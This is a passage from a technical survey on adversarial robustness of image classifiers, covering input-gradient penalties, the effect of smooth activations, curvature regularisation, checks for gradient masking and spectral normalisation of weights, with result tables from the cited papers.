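A penalty on the whole input-output Jacobian covers every logit, although most of ImageNet's thousand logits have little bearing on whether the network classifies a particular image correctly. Drucker and LeCun's original double backpropagation penalised only the loss gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute however many classes there are. Several groups later tried this penalty as a defence against attacks and mostly found it weaker than adversarial training. But in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used it on ImageNet with smooth activation functions and reached over 90% of the robust accuracy of the best adversarial training of the time, without training on any attacked images.

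### From an ℓ∞ budget to an ℓ1 penalty

Write L(x) for the loss at an input x. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can choose each component of δ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The loss rises most when every component takes the full size ε and the same sign as the matching component of the gradient. Each component then adds ε times the absolute value of its derivative, so the worst increase is

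ε · ‖∇L(x)‖₁

where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. For the gradient (0.3, −0.1, 0.2), the worst change is (ε, −ε, ε), and the loss rises by 0.3ε + 0.1ε + 0.2ε = 0.6ε. Under an ℓ2 budget the worst increase would be ε times the gradient's Euclidean length, or about 0.37ε.

The worst change is exactly the FGSM step. Adding ε‖∇L‖₁ to the loss therefore estimates, to first order, the loss that FGSM adversarial training would compute at the attacked image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimise a weighted version of this sum:

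λ_CE · L(x) + λ_GN · (ε/σ) · ‖∇L(x)‖₁

Here ε = 4/255, λ_CE = 0.8 and λ_GN = 1.2. The software divides pixel values by a standard deviation of σ = 0.225 before they enter the network, so ε/σ is the budget in the network's units. Because λ_GN/λ_CE = 1.5, training minimises, up to a constant factor, the first-order estimate for a budget of 6/255, compared with 4/255 in the main test.

The estimate can be much too low even when the logits are linear, because the cross-entropy loss steepens as the margin shrinks. In the earlier two-input example, with logit difference 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the loss at (1, 1) is 0.127 and the ℓ1 norm of its gradient is 0.834, so the estimate for ε = 0.3 is 0.377. The actual loss at the attacked point (0.7, 0.7) is 0.744.

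### What the loss gradient leaves out

In the formula given earlier for the loss gradient, each row ∇zₖ of the Jacobian has the weight pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. An incorrect class with almost no probability contributes almost nothing, so for most images, most of ImageNet's thousand classes have little effect on the penalty. Adding the same function to every logit can't affect any decision. It can change the Jacobian penalty but not the loss gradient, which is an advantage of penalising the loss gradient.

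The same weights let a network lower the penalty by becoming overconfident, because inflated logits make the loss gradient vanish without moving the boundary, as in the earlier example of gradient masking. Multiplying the logits of the two-input example by s changes the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient at (1, 1) to 7s/(1 + e²ˢ). This norm is 0.834 at s = 1, peaks at about 0.97 near s = 0.64, and falls to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ at s = 10. The first-order estimate for ε = 0.3 is then practically zero, but the actual loss at (0.7, 0.7) is 1.31. A Jacobian penalty discourages inflated logits because the Jacobian's norm grows in proportion to s.

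Some features of training make this escape harder. When the network misclassifies an image, inflated logits increase both the loss and its gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also blended pairs of training images and softened the labels. Softening set the target for the true class slightly below 100%, so extreme confidence increases the loss. These features probably help, but they don't rule out the escape.

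### Earlier results

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the squared Euclidean length of the loss gradient. They tested small convolutional networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and letters in assorted typefaces (notMNIST). Much of their evidence came from transferred attacks, in which an attacker computes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. The penalised networks resisted these well, and at large budgets they generally beat networks with FGSM adversarial training. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks computed on them directly. Boundary distance doesn't depend on where an attack comes from, so these direct attacks are the more informative test. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose the penalty strength by accuracy on transferred examples, which favoured the penalty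 in the transfer comparisons.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, made the method cheaper and used stronger tests. Double backpropagation differentiates the penalty by running backwards through the first backward pass. They replaced it with a finite difference. One backward pass gives the gradient's direction d, and the penalty compares the losses at x and at a point a short step h along d:

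‖∇L(x)‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)²

Training treats d as fixed, so it needs only one more ordinary backward pass. A similar formula, with d built from the signs of the gradient, approximates the squared ℓ1 norm. The CIFAR-10 experiments used four attacks on 1,000 images and kept the smallest successful change for each image. Two of the attacks were chosen because they do not depend on gradients near the image.

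| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5 points more robust than their best penalised networks. That fairly describes the gap between the λ = 1 network and the network adversarially trained at 2/255, when both are attacked with a budget of 8/255. The gap grows to 12.7 points when the comparison is with the network adversarially trained at 8/255. Training with the penalty took less than half as long as adversarial training at 8/255 and reduced clean accuracy by less.

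On ImageNet the penalty did worse. Finlay and Oberman penalised the squared Euclidean norm of the loss gradient in a ResNet-50 with ReLU activations. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Even by this generous standard, accuracy with the stronger penalty was only 47.2% at 2/255, compared with 9.8% for the undefended network, and it fell to 4.1% at 8/255. They did not have the computing power to run multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet, so they could not compare the two methods directly.

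### The Swin-B experiment

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used Swin-B, a base-size vision transformer that computes attention within local windows of the image. They started from a network with ordinary pre-training and trained it for another 100 passes through ImageNet. The comparison network was trained adversarially with three PGD steps at 4/255, following the strongest published recipe of the time. The robust accuracies are top-1 accuracies under AutoAttack.

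| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At the main budget, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time per batch. It still took about two and a half times as long as ordinary training and lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points, nearly as much as adversarial training did. The gap between the two defences is 0.4 points at 1/255 but 4.5 points at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that adversarial training at a smaller budget might have done better against smaller perturbations, so the small gap at 1/255 may overstate how well the penalty compares.

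At 2/255 this network has a top-1 accuracy of 66.2%, while Finlay and Oberman's earlier ImageNet network had a top-5 accuracy of 47.2%. The two experiments differ in architecture, activation function, norm, pre-training and training recipe, so this comparison alone can't identify the cause of the large improvement.

Strengthening the penalty closes only part of the gap. Raising λ_GN to 1.4 and lowering λ_CE to 0.6 increases their ratio from 1.5 to 2.3. After 30 more passes with these weights, robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher, at 52.48%, and clean accuracy was roughly 1.5 points lower, at about 76.2%. This was the highest robust accuracy at any penalty strength tested.

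They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at 8/255. The penalty gave 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, while adversarial training gave 69.81% and 42.05%. The 8-point gap in clean accuracy may overstate the penalty's advantage because the baseline looks weak. Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had a different architecture, reached 83.7% clean accuracy five years earlier.

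### Why the activation function matters

To find out why their results were so much better than earlier ones, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on ResNet-50. They replaced the ReLU activations in a pre-trained network with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions that resemble ReLU far from zero but bend gradually near it. The replacement reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained each network, including the unmodified ReLU version, for three passes. They then trained copies of each for 50 passes with the penalty or with adversarial training.

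| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust at 4/255 | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty, but by only 1 point with adversarial training. The ReLU network also lost clean accuracy with the penalty, which suggests that optimisation failed, rather than that accuracy was traded for robustness.

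A network with a single hidden unit shows where the difficulty comes from. Let the output be v·φ(wx + b), where φ is the activation function. The slope with respect to the input is

v · w · φ′(wx + b)

Reducing this slope by gradient descent requires its derivative with respect to each parameter. For the bias b, that derivative is v·w·φ″(wx + b), which contains the activation's second derivative. If v = 1 and w = 2, the slope with ReLU is 2 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Lowering b far enough would switch the unit off and remove the slope, but the derivative with respect to b is zero on both sides of the switch, so gradient descent on the slope leaves b unchanged. With SiLU, the same weights and wx + b = 0, the slope is 1 and its derivative with respect to b is also 1, so lowering b by 0.1 lowers the slope by about 0.1.

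ReLU has no second derivative at the switching point, and software uses zero there by convention, as *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) points out. For deeper networks, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the consequence that if a ReLU network computes a score from an internal representation, a penalty on the gradient of that score sends no training signal to the biases or to the earlier layers that produce the representation. With a cross-entropy loss, some signal gets through because the softmax probabilities are smooth functions of the biases. But this signal acts by changing the network's confidence, which needn't move the boundary.

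The weights are less affected. In the one-unit example, the derivative of the slope with respect to w is v·φ′ + v·w·x·φ″, and ReLU removes only the second term. Training can still shrink the weights of units that are on, but it can't learn which units to switch off. *NAE* (2026), which trains autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) with second-order derivatives, replaces ReLU with SiLU for the same reason. Its claim that ReLU leaves no signal about how the weights affect local sensitivity is too strong, because the first term remains.

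Gradient penalties can work with ReLU, despite the ResNet-50 result. Johansson and colleagues improved clean accuracy by penalising the Jacobian of ReLU networks, and Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks gained a good deal of robustness on CIFAR-10. Finite differences may have helped Finlay and Oberman. If a ReLU unit is off at x and on at x + hd, the difference between the losses at those points depends on the unit's bias, so training receives a signal about the switch. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues instead used exact derivatives, with a penalty strong enough to compete with adversarial training. They also found that performance collapsed, even in smooth networks, unless they used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a low initial learning rate. This could explain some of the earlier failures.

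The smoothest activation may not be the best. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation bends in adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side. The best activations therefore bent much more sharply than standard SiLU, for which this value is 0.5. Yu and colleagues trained each setting once and did not test gradient penalties, which depend on second derivatives more directly.

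### Curvature and the remaining gap

A small gradient at an image limits the loss only nearby. Finlay and Oberman state what else is necessary by using a different loss, ℓ(x), which is the highest wrong output minus the correct one. For this loss, −ℓ(x) is the margin. They define ω(ε) as the most by which ℓ can exceed its linear approximation within the budget, at any input. For an ℓ∞ budget, an image is then safe if

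margin − ω(ε) ≥ ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

The earlier curved example, with margin 1 − t² and the image at t = 0.1, shows the effect of including ω. Here ω(ε) = ε², and the condition 0.99 − ε² ≥ 0.2ε holds exactly up to ε = 0.9, which is the true distance. The estimate without ω was 4.95.

In a real network ω is too hard to compute, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling. For their strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network, the estimate implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but attacks produced 58.7%. The condition is proven only for the exact ω, so a sampled value cannot certify robustness.

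Other researchers have penalised the curvature itself. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed CURE, which compares the loss gradients at two nearby points. *The Dark Side* (2022), a study of attacks on machine learning for chip design, gives the penalty as

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z follows the gradient's direction. If the loss in the curved example is t² − 1, a step of 0.5 from t = 0.1 changes the gradient from 0.2 to 1.2. CURE's penalty is then 1, while the squared gradient at the starting point is only 0.04. A steep loss that rises in a straight line has no CURE penalty at all, so the method controls ω and leaves the slope to the ordinary training loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported robustness comparable to adversarial training. They found this somewhat surprising because earlier work had blamed adversarial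 examples on networks being too linear. Their tests predate AutoAttack.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin et al., 2019) proposed a related method that makes the loss surface closer to linear around each image. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu et al., 2022) groups it with methods that need adversarial examples during training, so their computation grows with the number of attack steps. It therefore loses some of the computational advantage of a plain gradient penalty.

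Curvature fell sharply even though Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not penalise it. At the original ImageNet images, the average spectral norm of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input was about a million for the ordinary Swin-B, 0.79 for the penalised one and 0.75 for the adversarially trained network. The average length of the gradient was 0.31 in both robust networks, so by these measures the two are almost identical at these images.

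Along the path from an image to its attacked version, the gradient, curvature and loss all grow faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. Within the 4/255 budget, an average measure of departure from linearity was more than twice as large in the penalised network. This fits the gap in robust accuracy between the two networks, which widens from 1/255 to 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network overfits to the clean images, becoming smoother where the gradient was measured during training than elsewhere.

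Results from applying the penalty at other points support this explanation. Ten further passes with the penalty applied to randomly noised images raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Applying it to attacked images for one pass, starting from the adversarially trained network, raised that network's robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49%. These gains are small, and the second depends on the attacks that the method was meant to avoid.

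The penalty may also be partly wasted. The weights pₖ − yₖ are largest when the network is confidently wrong, so the penalty acts strongly on misclassified images, where flattening the loss can't improve robust accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the penalised network had small gradients at many of these images, whereas the adversarially trained network's gradients there were mostly large.

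### Could flat gradients have misled the attacks?

Attacks that follow the loss gradient may fail against a network trained to make that gradient small, even if the network is not robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez found this problem in another defence, defensive distillation, which trains a network at a high softmax temperature and then uses it at the normal one. On two of their datasets, the distilled network's gradients were so small that they rounded to zero, and FGSM returned the original images. The apparent robustness disappeared when Ross and Doshi-Velez used perturbations computed on another network.

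PGD can also miss adversarial examples when a network has no defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, of which 0.25% survived ten steps of PGD. The average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was 0.030 on the surviving images and 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack succeeded on every surviving image. Without that result, the correlation between small gradients and surviving PGD would have suggested that these images were far from the decision boundary.

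The 2024 authors used AutoAttack for their main results and followed a published checklist for evaluating defences. Their appendix reports these accuracies for the penalised Swin-B at 4/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 51.58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 54% |
| PGD, 100 steps, on the adversarially trained Swin-B, then transferred | 63.59% |
| PGD, 100 steps, following the gradient instead of its signs | 65% |

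An attack computed on another network worked much worse than one computed on the penalised network. It should have worked better if masking had made the penalised network's gradients useless. Doubling AutoAttack's iterations, except in the gradient-free Square Attack, broke only another 0.02% of images. Adding two more attacks, one using the loss based on ratios of logit differences, broke another 0.08%.

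Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. This is a useful check because a large enough change can turn any image into any other. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies it to another defence for the same reason. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, one gradient attack on a ballot-reading network failed this check, leaving 16% accuracy even when it could change every pixel by the full brightness range.

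On CIFAR-10, going from PGD with five random restarts to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 7.1 points for the penalised network and 6.8 points for the adversarially trained one. A defence that depended on masking should have lost far more, because AutoAttack adds methods that avoid the usual loss gradient. The masked defence that Croce and Hein examined lost almost 40 points in the corresponding comparison. Substantial masking therefore seems unlikely in the 2024 networks.

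These checks don't rule out a stronger attack. The appendix has a heading for adaptive attacks, but it relies on AutoAttack's standard components and doesn't describe an attack designed for this penalty. Such an attack could exploit the main known weakness, the growth of the gradient away from clean images, by searching from many distant starting points. The transfer test used only one source network. The convergence tests show that running the same attacks for more iterations finds little more, but a different attack might succeed more often. Because none of these checks proves robustness, 51.58% remains an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

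The results also may not hold at other settings of the penalty. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and penalty strengths. Anyone who changes λ, the activation function or the training schedule would need to repeat the checks.

### Related penalties and later work

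Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried to improve robustness by changing the gradient's direction, without penalising its size. In robust networks, the gradient tends to be largest along the edges of objects in the image, so they trained a Swin-B to align the gradient of a likely class's logit with a map of the image's edges. Clean accuracy was 76.80%. Robust accuracy was 35.02%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. They take this as significant evidence that gradients resembling the image cause robustness.

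One failed variant weakens that conclusion. Aligning only the absolute values of the gradient with the edges also produced gradients that looked like the image, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. The gradient's smoothness seems to matter at least as much for robustness as its resemblance to the image.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, object that a loss-gradient penalty acts only through the labelled class and so misses fragile features connected with other classes. They instead penalise the gradient of log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which equals Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ, the loss gradient without the true-label term. For a confidently classified image, this is close to the gradient of the winning logit, so it needn't vanish as confidence rises.

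Yang and colleagues' penalty does not fully remove the loophole, however. If the logits in the two-input example are g and 0, where g is their difference, the penalty grows as training inflates g. If they are 0 and −g, the probabilities and the boundary are the same, but the penalty shrinks towards zero, as the loss gradient does. A network could therefore keep the penalty small by putting all its slope into the losing logits.

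No independent replication of the Swin-B result seems to have appeared by late 2026, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies across repeated training runs. The closest recent work supports their general account of where such methods succeed. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) finds adversarial directions from the network's weights, using a linear approximation of the network instead of differentiating with respect to the input. Training with this regulariser takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. On MNIST it matched three-step adversarial training for changes of up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length, and forty-step training up to 1.2%, but fell behind for larger changes, where the linear approximation is less accurate.

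## Penalising and normalising the spectral norms of weights

Penalties on the Jacobian or the loss gradient constrain the network only at the inputs where training applies them, so it may be steeper elsewhere. A limit on the weights applies everywhere, because the same weights process every input. The methods below limit the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant.

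### The product bound

Take a network that alternates weight matrices W₁ to W_d with activations. If two inputs lie a distance r apart, their images after the first matrix lie at most ‖W₁‖₂·r apart, where ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm. A bias shifts both images equally, so it drops out. An activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, such as ReLU, can't move them further apart. Repeating this for every layer gives

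Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_d‖₂

The bound can be very loose. Let the first matrix be diag(2, ½) and the second diag(½, 2). Their product is the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound, which is the product of the norms, is 4. It would be exact if both layers stretched the same direction most, but here the second layer halves the component that the first one doubles. Ten such pairs in a row still form the identity, but their bound is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

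Reducing the product of the spectral norms doesn't by itself move any decision boundary. In a plain ReLU network, dividing every matrix by its spectral norm and shrinking the biases to match shrinks all the logits by the same factor, so every decision stays the same. A network with unit spectral norms can therefore represent any decision boundary that an unrestricted network of the same shape can. This argument fails for networks with skip connections, because the rescaling doesn't affect those connections. The benefit has to come from training under the limit. An unrestricted network can lower its loss by scaling up its logits, while a network with a bounded slope can reach a large logit margin only at inputs far from the boundary.

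### A penalty or a division

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add a penalty to the training loss:

classification loss + (λ/2) · Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖₂²

The gradient of the spectral norm penalty for one matrix is λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and u₁ and v₁ are the matching left and right singular vectors. The penalty therefore shrinks only the largest singular value, whereas weight decay shrinks all of them. For the matrix diag(3, 1), a step that reduces the penalised values by 10% gives diag(2.7, 0.9) with weight decay and diag(2.7, 1) with the spectral penalty. The layer therefore keeps more of the information in directions with smaller singular values.

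Yoshida and Miyato wanted the penalty to improve accuracy on new data, and they compared it with weight decay on four combinations of network and dataset. With batches of 4,096 images, the spectral penalty gave the best test accuracy on all four. On CIFAR-100, a DenseNet (a convolutional network with many connections between layers) scored 63.9% without regularisation, 67.1% with weight decay and 69.7% with the spectral penalty. With batches of 64, weight decay did better on both CIFAR-100 networks, by 71.8% to 70.9% for the DenseNet. Yoshida and Miyato also claim that the spectral penalty gave the smallest gap between training and test accuracy everywhere except on STL-10. But for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with batches of 64, they report a gap of 8.0 points with weight decay and 9.5 with the spectral penalty.

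Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divided each weight matrix W by its spectral norm σ₁ instead of penalising the norm. Each layer the network computes with therefore has spectral norm 1, whatever values training gives to W. They designed this for image generators, which are trained to fool a discriminator, a second network that classifies images as real or generated. Training becomes unstable if the discriminator's slope grows without limit.

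The division changes the gradient too. If G is the average gradient with respect to the normalised matrix, the gradient with respect to W is

(G − λu₁v₁ᵀ)/σ₁

Here λ is the sum of the products of matching entries in G and W/σ₁, so it varies with the data. Subtracting λu₁v₁ᵀ leaves a gradient at right angles to W, so scaling up the whole matrix doesn't reduce the loss. With the 2017 penalty, λ is fixed, and the final norm depends on how much a larger norm would reduce the classification loss. Some later papers call the penalty "spectral normalization", so the name alone doesn't identify the method.

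### Power iteration

Both methods need σ₁ at every training step, and a full singular value decomposition would take too long. Power iteration, which Johansson and colleagues applied to the Jacobian, estimates it with two matrix products:

1. Draw a random vector v once, before training starts.
2. Compute Wv and scale it to length 1. Call the result u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and scale it to length 1. This is the new v.
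4. Take uᵀWv as the estimate of σ₁.
5. Use the estimate in the penalty or the division, update the weights, and keep v for the next training step.

For diag(2, ½) and a starting vector with equal components, the estimated spectral norm is 1.944 after one round and 1.9998 after two. Each round multiplies the ratio of the unwanted component to the wanted one by (σ₂/σ₁)², which is 1/16 here. If the two largest singular values were 2 and 1.9, that factor would be 0.90, and the ratio would take about 22 rounds to fall tenfold. One round per training step is still usually enough, because the weights change little between steps and each step starts from the previous step's v.

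Pan and Mishra (2021), in *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks*, object that one round of power iteration is often inaccurate and that the method may not converge if two singular values tie for the largest. In a tie, the vector v has no unique limit, but the estimate of σ₁ still converges. Inaccuracy is the more serious concern because the estimate can never exceed the true norm, so dividing by it can leave a layer's norm slightly above 1, which matters for issuing certificates.

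### Why a kernel's norm isn't the convolution's norm

A convolutional layer slides a small kernel of weights across an image. Both the 2017 and the 2018 methods flatten the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and take its spectral norm. This norm measures how much the layer can amplify one patch. But patches overlap, so a single pixel affects several outputs, and the norm reflects only one of them.

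Suppose a 3×3 kernel has one input and one output channel, and all nine weights are 1/3. The flattened kernel is a single row with Euclidean length 1, so its spectral norm is 1. If every pixel of an image equals 1, each output away from the edges is 9 × 1/3 = 3. The convolution therefore has a norm of about 3 on a large image. If the central weight is instead 1 and the others are 0, the flattened norm is still 1, and the convolution's norm is also 1 because it copies the image. For a k×k kernel, the convolution's norm can lie anywhere from the flattened norm to k times as much.

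Miyato and colleagues acknowledge that stride (the step between patches) and padding (the values added around the edges) affect the norm, but they treat the difference as a predetermined factor. The two kernels above show that the difference also depends on the weights, so no fixed correction can remove it. Brau and colleagues describe the 2018 method as dividing by the norm of the convolution itself, but the original paper did not do this.

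Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, estimate the true norm by running power iteration on the convolution. They replace the product Wv with an ordinary convolution and Wᵀu with a transposed convolution, using the layer's own stride and padding. Neither operation requires building the huge matrix that represents the whole layer. They also relax the constraint to

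W / max(1, σ₁/β)

so a layer whose norm is already below β stays as it is. With β = 1.6, a norm of 2 falls to 1.6 and a norm of 1.2 doesn't change.

They compared the two versions on AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, with β = 1.6. Their method gave both convolutional layers a norm of 1.60. With flattened kernels, the true norms were 7.72 and 7.45, so these two layers alone multiply the product bound by 57.5 instead of the intended 2.56. In most of their timing comparisons, the exact method took 1% to 11% longer than the flattened version.

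### Generalisation under attack

Adversarial training often works much better on the training images than on new ones. Farnia and colleagues prove a bound on this gap for networks under particular attacks. They count an attacked image as a margin failure if its margin is at most γ. With probability at least 1 − η over the choice of training set,

error on attacked new images ≤ margin failures on attacked training images + O(√(((B + ε)²d²h·log(dh)·Φ + d·log(dn·log M/η)) / (γ²n)))

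Here n is the number of training images, d the number of layers, h their width, B the greatest length of an input and ε the length of the attack. M limits how unequal the layers' spectral norms may be. The weights enter mainly through Φ. Without an attack, ε is zero and

Φ = Πᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖₂² · Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖₂²)

The first factor is the square of the product bound. The second measures how many directions each layer uses, and rescaling a layer doesn't change it. For FGM, the Euclidean version of the one-step FGSM attack, Φ gains a further factor:

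(1 + (ε/κ) · Πᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖₂ · Σᵢ Πⱼ≤ᵢ ‖Wⱼ‖₂)²

where κ is the smallest length that the loss gradient may have. This factor enters because a change in the weights also changes the direction of the attack.

In a five-layer network, lowering every spectral norm from 1.6 to 1 divides the unattacked Φ by 110, if the second factor stays the same. The same change divides the attacked Φ by more than 200,000 when ε/κ = 1. Farnia and colleagues measured similar reductions in AlexNet, by factors of about 10² for ordinary training and 10⁵ for training with FGM or its multi-step form.

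A smaller Φ is not enough to show better generalisation, because smaller logits also mean a smaller γ. If training merely rescales the logits, the two effects cancel in the unattacked bound. The margin divided by the normalising factor is a more informative measurement, and it also rose with spectral normalisation.

The theorem covers smooth activations but not ReLU, and it requires the loss gradient to have length at least κ for every label and at every point near the data. A very confident network violates this gradient assumption because its loss gradient is close to zero. Farnia and colleagues support the assumption with gradient lengths measured at training images, which can't establish it for all nearby points. The bound covers only error under the named attack, so it gives no certificate against other attacks.

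### The train–test gap in 42 experiments

The experiments used seven kinds of network and three datasets, CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN. For FGM and PGM (the same multi-step attack as PGD), the Euclidean length of the change was usually limited to 5% of the average image's length, and PGM took 15 steps. A third attack, WRM, replaces the fixed limit with a penalty on the squared length of the change. Farnia and colleagues chose β for each experiment on 500 validation images. They tested each adversarially trained network against the attack used in its training. The rows marked "none" give clean accuracy.

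| Dataset and network | Attack | Train | Test | Train, normalised | Test, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | none | 100% | 79% | 100% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | FGM, ℓ2 | 98% | 54% | 93% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | FGM, ℓ∞ | 100% | 51% | 67% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | PGM, ℓ2 | 99% | 50% | 92% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | WRM | 100% | 61% | 76% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | none | 100% | 80% | 100% | 83% |
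| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGM, ℓ2 | 99% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | PGM, ℓ2 | 100% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | PGM, ℓ2 | 99% | 97% | 100% | 97% |

Test accuracy rose in 31 of the 42 combinations and stayed the same, to the nearest point, in the other 11. The gains were largest on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training left the most room for improvement.

The gap narrowed partly because the fit to the training images got worse. For AlexNet under the ℓ∞ version of FGM, the gap fell from 49 points to 11, but test accuracy rose by only 5 points and the rest came from lower training accuracy. The ResNet under PGM still fitted every training image and kept a gap of 45 points. Spectral normalisation therefore helps regularise adversarial training but doesn't eliminate the overfitting.

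Other regularisers supply a good part of the same gain. For AlexNet with PGM training, Farnia and colleagues report these validation accuracies under attack:

| Regularisation | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Dropout | 52% |
| Batch normalisation | 54% |
| Weight decay | 55% |
| Spectral normalisation, flattened kernels | 55% |
| Spectral normalisation, true convolution norm | 60% |

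The comparison between the last two rows isn't quite fair. Farnia and colleagues chose β = 1.6 for their own method and reused it for flattened kernels, where the true norms were almost five times as large. A smaller β might have narrowed the 5-point difference. All of these tests also predate AutoAttack. The accuracies under the one-step FGM are the least trustworthy, given the earlier failure of FGSM training under AutoAttack.

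Normalisation added 5% to AlexNet's training time with PGM, where computing the attacks takes most of the effort, and 24% in ordinary training.

### Without adversarial training

There is less evidence that spectral limits work as a defence on their own. In ordinary training, normalisation raised clean accuracy in four of Farnia and colleagues' ten combinations and left it unchanged in six. The normalised AlexNet resisted all three attacks better than the ordinary one. Adversarial training alone gave more robustness than normalisation alone, and using both gave the most.

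Pan and Mishra report much larger effects for the penalty, which they tested on a 16-layer convolutional network that classifies German traffic signs. Their own variant estimates the norms faster by simplifying the kernels and applying a Fourier transform.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.45% | 61.04% | 45.62% | 40.06% |
| Penalty with power iteration | 91.72% | 88.25% | 76.31% | 69.30% |
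| Pan and Mishra's variant | 95.46% | 92.92% | 87.05% | 88.94% |

These figures are weak evidence. Pan and Mishra reshuffled the images and split them anew into training and test sets every ten passes, so after 200 passes the network had trained on nearly all of its test images. DeepFool is also unsuited to this kind of score. It sets no limit on the size of the perturbation and keeps searching until the class changes, so if an image keeps its class, the search has failed and the boundary may still be close.

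More recent comparisons don't settle the matter. Martnishn's 2026 experiments included spectral normalisation but no adversarial attacks. No one seems to have published a test of either method alone under AutoAttack in 2025 or 2026. Work on weight constraints has largely moved to networks whose Lipschitz constant is known by construction.

### Leaving out the last layer

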